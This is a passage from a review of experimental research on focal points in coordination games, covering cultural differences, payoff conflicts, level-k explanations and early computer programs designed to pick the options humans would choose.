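People can agree on the odd one out only if they are comparing the same options, which a list guarantees. Without a list, each person compares whatever options come to mind, and picking the odd one out is almost useless. An experiment that uses lists therefore tests odd-one-out reasoning under the conditions most favorable to it. The success of glass over three gems is weak evidence about whether such reasoning would help people who have to think of the options themselves.

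Even with lists, a player using the rule would have done significantly better than chance against people's choices in the first experiment in only 6 of the 16 categories. A rule that would work well if everybody followed it can still work badly for a player whose partner follows a different one.

Every rule that could be compared would produce more agreement with a list than without one, but actual agreement was higher without a list. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues therefore concluded that people use different mixtures of rules in the two cases. They estimated that without a list people mostly named a typical example or the best-known member, and that with a list they relied more on favourites. The estimated mixtures account for only about a tenth to a third of the difference in agreement, depending on whether the model allows for mistakes. The estimates are also unstable. The estimated share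 of people using the odd-one-out rule with a list is zero if one mixture has to fit all the categories, but averages 11 per cent if each category can have its own mixture.

The second experiment also leaves open the possibility that many people say 1, a choice Schelling attributed to logic, because it is the most familiar number. Without a list, people's guesses about which number another person would call the best known would have matched the answers of players in the first experiment about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guesses about which number another person would call the odd one out. Both rates are low, and the gap between them is small.

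Even the open questions supplied the category of answer. A student who had to match a partner's colour knew that the answer was a colour and that the partner knew this too. Schelling's man in the department store has to decide for himself whether to think about counters, exits or places he and his wife have already been. Neither kind of question measures how well people would do at choosing the category themselves.

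### Measuring what players notice

A player who makes an unusual choice may be reasoning badly or may have noticed something that others missed. To test variable frame theory, experimenters need a way to tell these cases apart. Janssen points out that if they infer the chance of noticing a feature from the choices themselves, they can make almost any choice fit the theory. In the earlier example of the ten blocks, they could explain the choice of a red block by assuming the player thought the mark was hard to see, and the choice of the marked block by assuming the player thought it was easy to see.

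Bacharach and Bernasconi therefore estimated separately how likely players thought others were to notice each feature. Janssen explains that they based these estimates on earlier experiments with the same people and on the participants' written reports. They then compared the theory's predictions with the choices people made when trying to match. The results confirmed most of the theory's claims, including the trade-off between how rare a feature is and how likely the partner is to notice it.

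This tests both the theory and the method of measuring what people notice, so if a prediction had failed, it would have been hard to say which was wrong. Written reports may also be inaccurate, because someone who has just chosen a marked block may overestimate how obvious the mark was. Charness and Sontuoso later avoided part of this problem by changing what players noticed instead of only measuring it.

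### Friends and strangers

People who know each other share more knowledge than strangers do, which could help them find a shared answer or give them too many candidates. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, tested this with 308 participants in two waves of a Swiss Army officer training course in 2016 and 2017. The officer candidates lived together for four weeks in classes of about 25. Each participant received a booklet with a photograph of a partner. In the close group, the partner was a classmate. In the distant group, the partner was someone the participant was unlikely to have met, either a soldier from an earlier course or a Swiss student. Participants rated their closeness to classmates at 3.96 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.47 for distant partners, so the close pairs were well acquainted but not necessarily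 good friends.

In three of the games, players named any positive number, any year or any Swiss town, with a prize of 30 Swiss francs for a match. Closeness made no significant difference for numbers or towns. It helped with years in the first wave, when the agreement rate was about 0.24 in the distant group and 0.43 in the close group. Most of the close group wrote 2016, then the current year. In the second wave, the rate was about 0.38 in both groups.

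In the first wave, the most common number was 1 in the close group (23 per cent of answers) and 7 in the distant group (22 per cent). The soldiers' answers were much less concentrated than those of the matchers in 1994. The number 7 was also the most common answer in 1994 among the pickers, who were not asked to match.

In another game, participants chose one of three slices of a pie. The bottom slice stood out because it was white, and a match on any slice paid the same. Closeness made coordination worse in this game. In the first wave, 67 per cent of the distant group chose the white slice, compared with 52 per cent of the close group, and the agreement rates were 0.52 and 0.40 respectively. The second wave showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Perhaps people who knew their partner looked for a personal reason to prefer a slice and missed the obvious one, but the experiment didn't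 test this.

In two further pies, a match on the white slice paid less than a match on another slice. Agreement fell to about a third, the rate expected from random choice, and closeness didn't restore it. With three slices, a rate that low means the answers were spread almost evenly across them. Some participants apparently still chose the white slice because it was conspicuous, while others chose a better-paid one, so they no longer had a common rule.

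Gächter and colleagues caution against generalising from these results before anyone has replicated them. Other evidence on closeness is also modest. *Testing team reasoning* describes an online experiment designed to make people identify with their partner's group, in games where only the payoffs distinguished the options. The attempt didn't have the expected effect. People who felt closer to their partners made somewhat more of the choices that team reasoning recommends, but the correlation was only 0.18 and can't show that closeness caused the choices.

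The Swiss study also leaves out much of what one would expect friends to be good at. To compare the two groups fairly, Gächter and colleagues calculated how often each participant's answer would match that of someone else in the same treatment and wave, rather than how often actual partners matched. If two classmates had discovered that they came from the same small town and both wrote its name, they would have won the prize, but their answers would have counted as failures under this measure unless other participants had also named that town.

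## Laboratory experiments in which players' interests conflict

Suppose the couple who lose each other in the department store disagree about where to meet. He prefers the sports section, she prefers the travel agency, and each knows the other's preference. Schelling thought an obvious place could still bring them together, because any meeting is better than none. He wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal" (quoted in Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022, *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*).

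In what game theorists call a Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but the match that earns more is different for each player. The experiments in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) showed that even a small difference in earnings can matter a great deal, contrary to what people had assumed for decades.

### A ten-cent difference

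In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, people chose between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match on either building was worth 100 to both players, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower. When a match on the Sears Tower was instead worth 100 to Player 1 and 101 to Player 2, and a match on the AT&T Building was worth the reverse, only about 60 per cent chose the Sears Tower. About half chose it when the 101 was replaced with 110. The chance of a match fell from 0.82 with equal payoffs to about 0.5 in both unequal cases.

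In the main experiment, people played for money and chose between options labeled X and Y. The results come from *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford, 2008), a talk on this and related work. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen Player 1 matches a randomly chosen Player 2.

| A match on X pays Players 1 and 2 | A match on Y pays Players 1 and 2 | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
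|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 0.64 |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 0.38 |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 0.46 |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 0.47 |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, people matched less often than if they had flipped coins, because most players in both roles chose the option that was better for their partner. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option that was better for themselves, so they again tended not to match.

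Players would have done better to ignore the ten cents. If everyone had chosen X as often as in the equal game, Player 1s would have earned about $3.18 on average instead of about $1.90, even though X is the worse option for them.

### The level-k explanation

Crawford and his co-authors explain this with a version of level-k theory. If the payoffs are equal, their level-0 player leans towards X. If the payoffs differ at all, the level-0 player ignores the labels and has a probability p, a little above one half, of choosing the option that pays them more.

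A level-1 Player 1 therefore expects Player 2 to choose X with probability p. In the ten-cent game, X is worth 5p to her and Y is worth 5.10(1 − p), so X is better if p is above 0.505. In the one-dollar game, Y is worth 6(1 − p), and X is better only if p is above 0.545. Suppose that p is 0.52:

| Game | Value of X to a level-1 Player 1 | Value of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-cent difference | $2.60 | $2.45 | X, the partner's favourite |
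| One-dollar difference | $2.60 | $2.88 | Y, her own favourite |

A level-1 Player 2 reasons in the same way, so in the ten-cent game he chooses Y, Player 1's favourite, and the two fail to match. Level-2 players expect this and do the opposite of level-1 players in the same role, so two level-2 players also fail to match. Players match only when one is at level 1 and the other at level 2. If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, that happens 42 per cent of the time, and no mixture of the two levels can raise the rate above 50 per cent.

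With that mixture, the predicted shares of players choosing X in the unequal games are all within ten percentage points of the actual shares. On this account, a ten-cent difference destroys the focal point even if no player cares much about the money, because it changes what players expect of a partner who doesn't think strategically.

However, the model assumes this sudden change rather than explaining it. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, point out that if many level-0 players still chose the salient label when the payoff difference was small, all higher-level players would choose it too, and they would match. The model also produces the switch from the partner's favourite to one's own only if p lies between 0.505 and 0.545, a suspiciously narrow range.

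The evidence is better for the change in expectations than for the narrow range. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the X and Y games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The students played in teams of two, and each sent their teammate a suggested choice with an explanation. This message was their only way to influence the teammate, so they had an incentive to give their real reasons. Based on the suggested choices, the chance of a match was 0.93 in the game with equal payoffs and about 0.5 in all three games with unequal payoffs.

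Research assistants classified the messages. Among those that might have involved at least one step of reasoning about the other team, 49 of 56 in the equal game started from the idea that a label attracts people. In the game with the smallest payoff difference, four euro cents, 9 of 92 started from that idea, while 70 started from the idea that people go for their own higher payoff. One student wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", expected the other team to think the same, and so suggested the option that was better for the student's own team.

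Unlike the American players, a small majority in both roles suggested their own favourite even when the difference was smallest. The failure to match therefore looks more robust than the tendency to defer to the partner.

*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) reports that larger stakes led people to match on the salient label more often when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal.

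### Objects that lie nearer one player

In the games so far, a player had to accept or reject a particular split of the money. When people divide things up, they more often claim objects, and an object may seem to belong with one person. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, designed an experiment around this idea and found that where the objects lay strongly affected what players claimed. Other researchers have since had computer programs play a version of the game. The 2017 experiment used a simpler version of the 2013 game with 118 students at the University of East Anglia.

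Two players see a square grid with their bases on opposite sides and two discs in between. Without communicating, each claims whichever discs they want. Each earns the value of the discs they claimed, unless both claimed the same disc, in which case neither earns anything.

This is a divergence game, meaning that players succeed only by choosing different options. The rule "take the disc nearer to you" sends them to different discs, whereas "take the left-hand disc in the picture" would send them to the same one if both saw the same picture. To measure how much nearness helped, the researchers compared games in which each player was nearer to a different disc with games in which both discs were equally far from both players.

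To create a conflict, they made one disc worth £11 to whoever got it and the other worth £10, or used values of £16 and £5. They also ran games in which each disc could be worth either amount to either player. In some of these, players knew only their own values, and in others they didn't know anyone's. These are the average chances of agreement:

| What players knew | Disc values | One disc nearer each player | Both discs equally far |
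|---|---|---|---|
| All values equal | £10 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Both wanted the same disc | £10 and £11 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Both wanted the same disc | £5 and £16 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Own values only | £10 and £11 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Own values only | £5 and £16 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Nobody's values | £10 and £11 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Nobody's values | £5 and £16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The cue raised the chance of agreement by 0.32 when the discs had the same value, by 0.11 when their values differed by £1, and by 0.05 when they differed by £11. So a £1 difference removed about two-thirds of the cue's benefit.

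These figures understate the cue's strength. If 60 per cent of players take the nearer disc, the chance of agreement is only 0.52, and if 80 per cent do, it is 0.68. In the £1 conflict, 73 per cent of players who claimed a single disc claimed the nearer one.

The players who stood to gain from the cue followed it less. When the nearer disc was worth £11, 62 per cent of players claimed only that disc, compared with 77 per cent when it was worth £10. A player who leaves the £11 disc for the partner claims the £10 disc instead. If the partner claims that disc too, as is likely, both get nothing. With £16 at stake, the favoured players were more likely than the others to follow the cue, by 66 to 58 per cent. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, again found that players favoured by position sometimes don't accept the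 advantage.

### When players know less about the payoffs

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know exactly what an outcome is worth to someone else. Isoni and colleagues suspected that experiments exaggerate how much conflicting interests hurt coordination because they show players exact payoffs, and that players who knew less about each other's payoffs would rely more on position.

This didn't happen when players knew only their own values. Suppose a disc is equally likely to be worth £5 or £16 to the partner. If both players take the nearer disc, they always agree and earn £10.50 each on average. If each takes the disc worth more to them, they agree only half the time and earn £8. Yet 82 per cent of players who claimed one disc claimed the more valuable one. With values of £10 and £11, agreement was significantly lower than when both players could see that they wanted the same disc.

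Players who knew nobody's values did better, but not as well as when all values were equal. They had no reason to prefer the farther disc, since both were worth the same to them on average. Even so, about 20 per cent of those who claimed one disc took the farther one, compared with 9 per cent in the equal game.

Isoni and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. Knowing that a conflict is possible may stop players from thinking of themselves as a team, or the extra rules may make the game harder to understand. Confusion seems to better explain the claims on the farther disc, because even a player who cared only about their own earnings should have taken the nearer one.

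### Making the label more salient

Rojo Arjona and colleagues tried to make the label more salient without changing what players knew. Players saw a pie with one red slice and the rest white, and earned money if they chose the same slice. One white slice had different payoffs from the red one, and any other white slices had the same payoffs as the red. Each of the 210 participants saw pies with only one number of slices, either two, three, seven or eleven. The researchers expected the red slice to stand out more as the number of white slices grew.

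| Red slice pays | White slice with its own payoffs pays | Chose red, 2 slices | Chose red, 11 slices | Chance of a match, 2 slices | Chance of a match, 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 70% | 92% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 10.10, 10 | 10, 10.10 | 54% | 77% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 15, 6 | 6, 15 | 54% | 72% | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 12, 9 | 10, 11 | 35% | 51% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 11, 10 | 9, 12 | 75% | 77% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
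| 20, 10 | 10, 11 | 72% | 64% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 18, 12 | 10, 11 | 85% | 72% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 4% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.59 |

In the second and third rows, the degree of conflict is constant. The gap between the players' earnings is the same whichever slice they match on, and only which player earns more changes. With two slices, people matched about half the time, much as in the X and Y games. With eleven, they chose red considerably more often and matched somewhat more often. How often people chose red did not differ statistically significantly between three, seven and eleven slices, so much of the benefit may come from just making red the odd one out.

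Neither level-k reasoning nor team reasoning predicts this improvement without extra assumptions. Crawford's level-0 player ignores labels whenever the payoffs differ, and red was already the best choice for a team reasoner. A more natural reading is that some players overlook the red slice as a solution, and fewer do when it is more conspicuous.

The extra slices didn't have this effect when one outcome was also more equal or worth more in total. In the game that pays 11 and 10 on red, the red slice is the more equal choice, and three-quarters of players already chose it with only two slices. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that the label could add little more in such games. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share choosing red fell in the game that pays 18 and 12 on red. Both players earn more on red in that game, so their interests don't conflict.

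One possible reason is that adding slices also makes the white slice with different payoffs stand out more. In the eleven-slice pie, ten slices pay 18 and 12, and only one pays 10 and 11. A player looking for the odd one out could choose the red slice for its colour or the white slice that pays 10 and 11 for its payoffs. The researchers similarly suggest that more slices may increase the appeal of the more equal outcome, but they call this speculation.

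A more salient label can even make players less likely to match. In the last row, almost everyone chose the white slice in the two-slice pie because it paid both players more. With the eleven-slice pie, about a quarter chose red instead, and the chance of a match fell from 0.93 to 0.59.

In a second experiment, 98 people each saw all four kinds of pie. They chose red more often than people in the first experiment, and the number of slices no longer had a significant effect. In the two-slice game that pays 10.10 and 10, 85 per cent chose red, compared with 54 per cent in the first experiment. For pies with two and three slices, the gap between the experiments widened as people played more rounds, although nobody learned the results until the end. Players who had recognised red as the answer in a large pie apparently applied the idea to small ones.

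### When a label still works

A label seems more likely to help players coordinate when it gives each of them a role. X is more prominent than Y, but that gives Player 1 no reason to accept the smaller prize. A disc on one player's side of the table more naturally belongs to that player. This may be why position still helped a little in the £5 and £16 game, while people choosing between X and Y did worse than chance when the prizes differed by only ten cents. But other differences between the experiments might also explain this. Position was the stronger cue even without a conflict, and each person in the disc experiment played many games, whereas Crawford and his co-authors used a separate group for each game.

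An older experiment also suggests that roles matter. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes how Russell Cooper and co-authors had pairs play a Battle of the Sexes in which a match gave one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached the outcome that favoured one player, called Row, 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 62 per cent when Row moved first, even though the other player couldn't see Row's move. Players apparently took moving first as a sign that Row should get more.

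A label also works better if no other solution competes with it. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players had to divide £10, which they could win only by pooling their four aces. Each player separately demanded an amount, and both got nothing if the demands came to more than £10. When each held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other one, about half of the players in each position still demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded £2.50, but 12 per cent of those with three demanded £7.50. The aces influenced people, but an equal split remained more attractive than a split in proportion to the aces.

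An equal split can attract people even without a label. Two of Faillo and colleagues' games offered a choice between payoffs of 10 and 9, 9 and 10, and a third pair. When the third pair was 9 and 9, 69 per cent of players chose it, compared with only 5.6 per cent when it was 9 and 8. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players talk as they negotiated over objects on a table. These players also strongly tended to agree on efficient divisions that were as equal as possible, even though the objects' positions sometimes suggested a different division.

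Players' payoffs can be unequal without their interests conflicting. If every option pays one player 10 and the other 5, the second player may resent it but has no reason to prefer one option to another. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated inequality from conflict in *The pizza night game* and found that inequality didn't stop players from using labels to coordinate, and that the main barrier was players wanting different outcomes.

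## How focal points differ between cultures

In almost every experiment so far, both players came from the same population, often students at one university. A stranger from another country may not find the same answer obvious. This raises three questions: whether different populations choose different focal points, whether mixed pairs match less often than pairs from the same population, and whether people adjust when they learn where a partner comes from.

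In a pure coordination game, simple arithmetic links different choices to fewer matches. Suppose that a share p_j of one population and a share q_j of another choose option j, and that nobody adjusts to the partner. In large populations, the average of the two agreement rates exceeds the cross-agreement by

```
(Σ p_j² + Σ q_j²) / 2 − Σ p_j × q_j = ½ Σ (p_j − q_j)²
```

Mixed pairs never match more often than same-population pairs do on average, because the gap between the two rates depends on the squared differences between the populations' choice frequencies. Squaring also means that small differences have little effect. If 80 per cent of one population and 70 per cent of the other say heads, same-population pairs match 63 per cent of the time on average and mixed pairs 62 per cent. If 80 per cent of one population say heads and 80 per cent of the other say tails, the figures are 68 and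 32 per cent.

The rule can fail when interests conflict. If members of one population always claim the bigger prize and members of another always give way, pairs from the same population never match, while mixed pairs always do. Researchers have to test mixed pairs directly in such games.

### Equal and unequal splits in India and the United States

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran a coordination game online with over 1,000 people, most of them living in India or the United States. Each player chose one of three ways to divide some money with a partner, and both got nothing unless they chose the same one. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release about the study, one division paid each player 30 cents. The other two paid one player 50 cents and the other 20, a slightly larger total.

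All three matches are equilibria, so a player's best choice depends on what they expect their partner to do. Accepting 20 cents is better than choosing the equal split if the partner is more than one and a half times as likely to claim 50 cents as to choose the equal split. Jackson described the reasoning of someone who expects an unequal split as "I'm willing to settle for the 20".

Most players chose the equal split, but players in India chose an unequal one significantly more often than players in the United States, sometimes even when it left them with the smaller amount. Indian players also responded more strongly when the experimenters prompted them to choose an unequal split.

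Players predicted their own population's choices better than the other population's. As Jackson put it, people "would project their own culture onto the other culture". Indian players could usually tell that other Indian players would choose an unequal split, but they wrongly expected Americans to do the same. The Americans expected the Indian players to choose as Americans did.

Mixed pairs matched significantly less often and earned significantly less than pairs from the same population. This is the best evidence here that mixing populations makes coordination harder, because the sample was large and the researchers measured choices, predictions and matches in the same game.

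It is less clear how far the result extends to focal points that depend on labels. The players were choosing between payoffs, so they may have differed mainly in how they thought people divide money. The sample also came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whose workers may not be representative of either country. Thirty cents is probably also worth more to a worker in India than to one in the United States, which alone could affect how people play.

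### Schelling's questions in 45 countries

Some evidence about labels comes from *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009), in which Abitbol gave versions of Schelling's puzzles to 199 people from 45 countries, with no more than 8 per cent from any one country. He recruited them by e-mail from active members of the TED Talks website. They answered an online survey in English and were not paid.

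Abitbol changed some of the questions. Few people outside the United States know New York well, so he instead asked participants to meet a partner in a capital city during a trip around the world. He also replaced the ballot with another of Schelling's puzzles, in which two parachutists land in different places and must find each other using identical maps. The last column of the table gives the p-value, the chance of seeing differences between cultural groups at least as large as those observed if culture made no difference.

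| Puzzle | Schelling's respondents | Abitbol's participants | p-value for culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads 86% | Heads 69% | 0.387 |
| One of six printed numbers | 7, 100 or 13: 90% | 7, 100 or 13: 67% | 0.713 |
| One square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left 59%, whole diagonal 93% | Upper left 18%, whole diagonal 52% | 0.384 |
| Where to meet | Grand Central, an absolute majority | London or Paris 54% | 0.466 |
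| When to meet | Noon, virtually all | Noon 30% | 0.048 |
| Any positive number | 1: 40% | 7: 16%, 2: 14%, 1: 8% | 0.567 |
| Any amount of money | 1 million: 29% | 1 million: 26% | 0.409 |
| Split $100 into two piles | 50–50: 88% | 50–50: 83% | 0.250 |
| Where to meet on the map | Bridge 88% | Bridge 25% | 0.678 |

People from many countries agreed more often than they would have by chance. For example, the share who chose the upper left corner was about three times the 6 per cent expected from random choice. But they agreed less often than Schelling's sample on nearly every puzzle, and much less often on some.

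Abitbol reports no significant differences between cultural groups' answers, although the p-value for noon is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine independent tests, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck, so the noon result is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

The tests could easily have missed real differences, though. Participants placed themselves in one of ten cultural groups, and the smallest, African, had only about eight people (4 per cent of the sample). Abitbol's summary also combines London with Paris. If his test did the same, it couldn't have detected one group favouring London and another favouring Paris.

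Cultural diversity may not explain the lower agreement. Participants had no money at stake and nobody supervised them, so some may not have tried hard to match. Their most common answers to the number question fit this explanation. They were 7 and 2, the same as among people in Mehta and colleagues' 1994 experiment who picked a number without trying to match anyone. In the grid puzzle, participants had to remember their square and mark it on the next page, which may also have lowered agreement.

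Abitbol compared his whole sample with earlier ones. He did not compare mixed pairs with same-culture pairs from the same survey, so his comparison can't show whether mixed pairs did worse. He concludes that the results cast some doubt on explanations of focal points that rely only on culture. That is fair, but it doesn't mean that culture has no effect.

### Chinese students and tax administrators

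Two groups from one country can also differ. Dai, Zheng and Zizzo (2023), in *Theories of reasoning and focal point play with a matched non-student sample*, compared 42 students at Renmin University in Beijing with 62 tax administrators attending a training course there. They chose tax administrators because many of the university's graduates take similar public sector jobs.

Each player chose one slice of a three-slice pie and earned money if their partner chose the same slice. The experimenters rotated the pie at random for each player, so players couldn't use position to coordinate. Two slices were equivalent and the third paid less, as in Faillo and colleagues' game with two tens and a nine. A team reasoner should therefore choose the third slice, and a level-k player one of the other two. The table shows how many people chose the third slice, alongside Faillo and colleagues' results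 from Italian students in the corresponding games.

| Payoffs on the two equivalent slices (yuan) | Payoffs on the third slice | Tax administrators | Chinese students | Italian students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 and 100, 100 | 90, 80 | 18% | 19% | 12% |
| 100, 90 and 90, 100 | 80, 70 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 100, 100 and 100, 100 | 90, 90 | 21% | 26% | 14% |
| 100, 90 and 90, 100 | 80, 80 | 24% | 48% | 44% |

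In the first three games, most people in all three groups avoided the third slice, as level-k theory predicts. In the last game, the third slice was the only one that paid both players equally, and nearly half of the students in each country chose it, but only a quarter of the Chinese tax administrators did. So the Chinese students behaved more like the Italian students than like the tax administrators. Two groups of Europeans also behaved differently from each other in the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. A difference between two national samples may therefore have more to do with who took part than with nationality.

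Dai and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether the students disliked unequal payoffs. Eighteen students first chose how to divide money between themselves and someone else, without having to match the other person's choice. On average, 11 per cent chose an equal division when an unequal one paid both people more, but 39 per cent of the same students chose the equal slice in the last pie game. The researchers concluded that equal payoffs encourage team reasoning more among students than among tax administrators. That conclusion is tentative because no tax administrators took part in the second experiment, as the university had stopped running the training courses by then.

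Tax administrators and students coordinated at similarly low rates, not far above chance. The chance of a match was between 0.34 and 0.42 for tax administrators and between 0.33 and 0.41 for students, while random choice would give 0.33. Dai and colleagues didn't pair players across countries or compare different kinds of label, and they call for more systematic work on cultural differences.

### Knowing where a partner comes from

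People who know that another population plays differently could try to adjust, but this can backfire if both players do it. An American who has read Jackson and Xing's study might choose an unequal split to suit an Indian partner, while the partner, who has also read it, chooses the equal split. They miss each other because both adjusted, like the husband who waits among the books while his wife waits by the tools. Adjusting helps only if both players have some idea of who will do it.

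Most experiments in which people learn their partner's origin use a different kind of game, the stag hunt. Each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more if both choose it. Suppose the safe option always pays 6, while the risky one pays 10 if the partner also chooses it and nothing otherwise. A player should take the risk only if the partner is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Both players would prefer that both take the risk, so they need confidence in each other more than a way to choose between equally good options.

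Peryman and Kelsey (2020), in *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, expected players to feel less sure about a partner from another culture and therefore to play more safely. Stoddard and Leibbrandt (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Relevance and Scope of Nationality*, tested a similar idea with people from Japan, Korea and China. Players who knew only that their partner shared their nationality were more likely to take the risk. The size of this effect varied by nationality, and it weakened when players learned other things about their partner. Players took the risk about as often with a foreign partner as with one whose nationality they didn't know, so there was no sign that a different nationality made them more cautious.

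*An Experimental Study on the Relevance and Scope of Culture*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports that giving players information about their partner generally made mismatches more likely. This could happen if some players respond to the information and others don't. If everyone takes the risk 90 per cent of the time, two players mismatch 18 per cent of the time. If the information makes them more hesitant and they take the risk only 70 per cent of the time, they mismatch 42 per cent of the time.

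A newer experiment found that players did respond to a foreign partner, though not always by becoming more cautious. *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures* (Camera, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024) reports on a stag hunt that Chinese and American participants played online. The Americans, especially the women, took the risk more often with a Chinese partner than with an American one, while Chinese men took it less often with an American partner than with a Chinese one. An American woman who takes the risk with a Chinese man may well end up with nothing. Even so, the researchers found that playing across cultures could sometimes lead to better outcomes.

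The same fact about a partner can also affect play differently in different countries. Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger (2021) compared how people in India and Norway responded to a partner's gender. In India, less educated participants, mainly women, played more "hawkishly" against a woman, while in Norway, highly educated men played more hawkishly against a man. Telling both players more about each other may not give them a common clue, because they may draw different conclusions from the same information.

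Mixed pairs can also coordinate better than pairs from the same group. Ideas for India's *Learning to cooperate in a culture of honour* (2019) describes a repeated coordination game among high- and low-caste men in rural Uttar Pradesh. Most low-caste pairs quickly settled on the cooperative outcome, while most high-caste pairs didn't, and mixed pairs cooperated more than high-caste pairs. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* reports that 122 men in ten villages took part and says the difference may depend on whether a player takes a loss caused by his partner as an insult. That would matter much less to strangers who play only once.

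### Which cues might travel

Some cues are visible in the puzzle itself, such as which option comes first, which is largest and which differs from the rest. Other cues require local knowledge, such as a city's landmarks, the date of a holiday or a region's usual dishes. There is little evidence that the visible cues work across cultures more often than the local ones, though it is natural to expect this.

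Some of the difference between cultures comes from local knowledge. Someone who has never heard of Grand Central can't choose it, and the students who picked Norwich from a list of cities knew their partners were in Norwich too.

Abitbol's results don't fit that division as neatly. The equal split, which needs no local knowledge, held up best. But the share choosing the bridge was 63 percentage points lower than in Schelling's sample, even though everyone could see it on the map. The upper left corner also did badly, and reading direction can't explain much of that, since Middle Eastern participants made up only 9 per cent of the sample. If all of them had chosen another corner and everyone else had behaved like Schelling's respondents, about 54 per cent would still have chosen the upper left. London and Paris did well although the question requires some geography, so people from different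 cultures may choose the same landmark if it is famous enough.

People may also notice different things in the same picture. Abitbol describes an experiment in which the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American participants. When describing what they had seen, the Japanese participants said more about the background and how things were related than the Americans did. In variable frame theory, the two groups may have different frames, so an object that is the odd one out to one group may not be to the other.

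*Collectivism-individualism* compared Israeli and Chinese players in games like those of Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, where players assign circles to squares. The Chinese players coordinated better, even though these games require no local knowledge. The researchers caution that the difference may partly result from how they designed the games, and they recommend testing a larger and more varied set of games.

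Two cultures can also share a rule without sharing the knowledge needed to apply it. For example, Mannheim is the odd one out in a list of capitals only to someone who knows that the other cities are capitals. The result of "take the first" can depend on language. On an alphabetical list of France, Germany and Spain, it leads an English speaker to France but a French speaker to Germany, which is called Allemagne in French. The rule also gives different results for a coin toss, because English speakers say "heads or tails" while the French expression, "pile ou face", puts tails first.

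Abitbol avoided this problem by asking everyone in English, so he could recruit only people who understood it. To test the distinction properly, researchers would need to pair people across countries, give each person the options in their own language, and compare puzzles that require local knowledge with puzzles that don't. They would also need to look beyond students and internet users, who may share more films, news and English than most people in their countries do.

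## Programs that were given or taught human focal points

A programmer who wants a machine to choose what people would choose can write the rules into it or have it learn them from people's answers. Researchers tried both long before language models could play coordination games.

### Rules written by hand

The computer scientists Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein set out the idea in the opening paper of Steiner and Müller's *Pre-Proceedings of the 3rd European Workshop* (1991). They imagined robots on Mars that lose radio contact and have to find each other. The robots didn't know the terrain well enough to agree on a meeting place beforehand. If one member of the team is human, the robot also has to look for the kind of place a human would think of.

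Since the payoffs don't favour any meeting place, the robot has to reason about the places themselves, but almost every option has something special about it. For example, in Schelling's puzzle about dividing $100, Kraus and Rosenschein give the far-fetched argument for 16–84 that Americans elected Wilson in 1916 and Reagan in 1984, and the two names have the same number of letters. The split is still a bad choice, because the partner is unlikely to think of that reason. Kraus and Rosenschein therefore used step-logic, which represents the time an agent spends reasoning, to take account of how hard an option is to find.

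Kraus and Rosenschein developed the approach with Maier Fenster through the 1990s. In *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000), they compared step-logic with a method based on decision theory, which could more naturally include how much the agents valued each option. They looked for four properties, which Aharon and colleagues later spelled out for language models:

| Property | An option has it if | Example |
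|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | It is the only one with some feature | The only bridge on a map |
| Uniqueness complement | It is the only one without some feature | Mannheim, the only city on a list that isn't a capital |
| Centrality | The options are symmetric around it | The middle square of a three-by-three grid |
| Extremeness | It has the most or the least of something | 1, the smallest positive whole number |

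Simulations on randomly generated problems suggested that both methods were effective. In one task, two robots had to choose the same object from a small set. They did so "in a very high percentage of cases", according to *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010).

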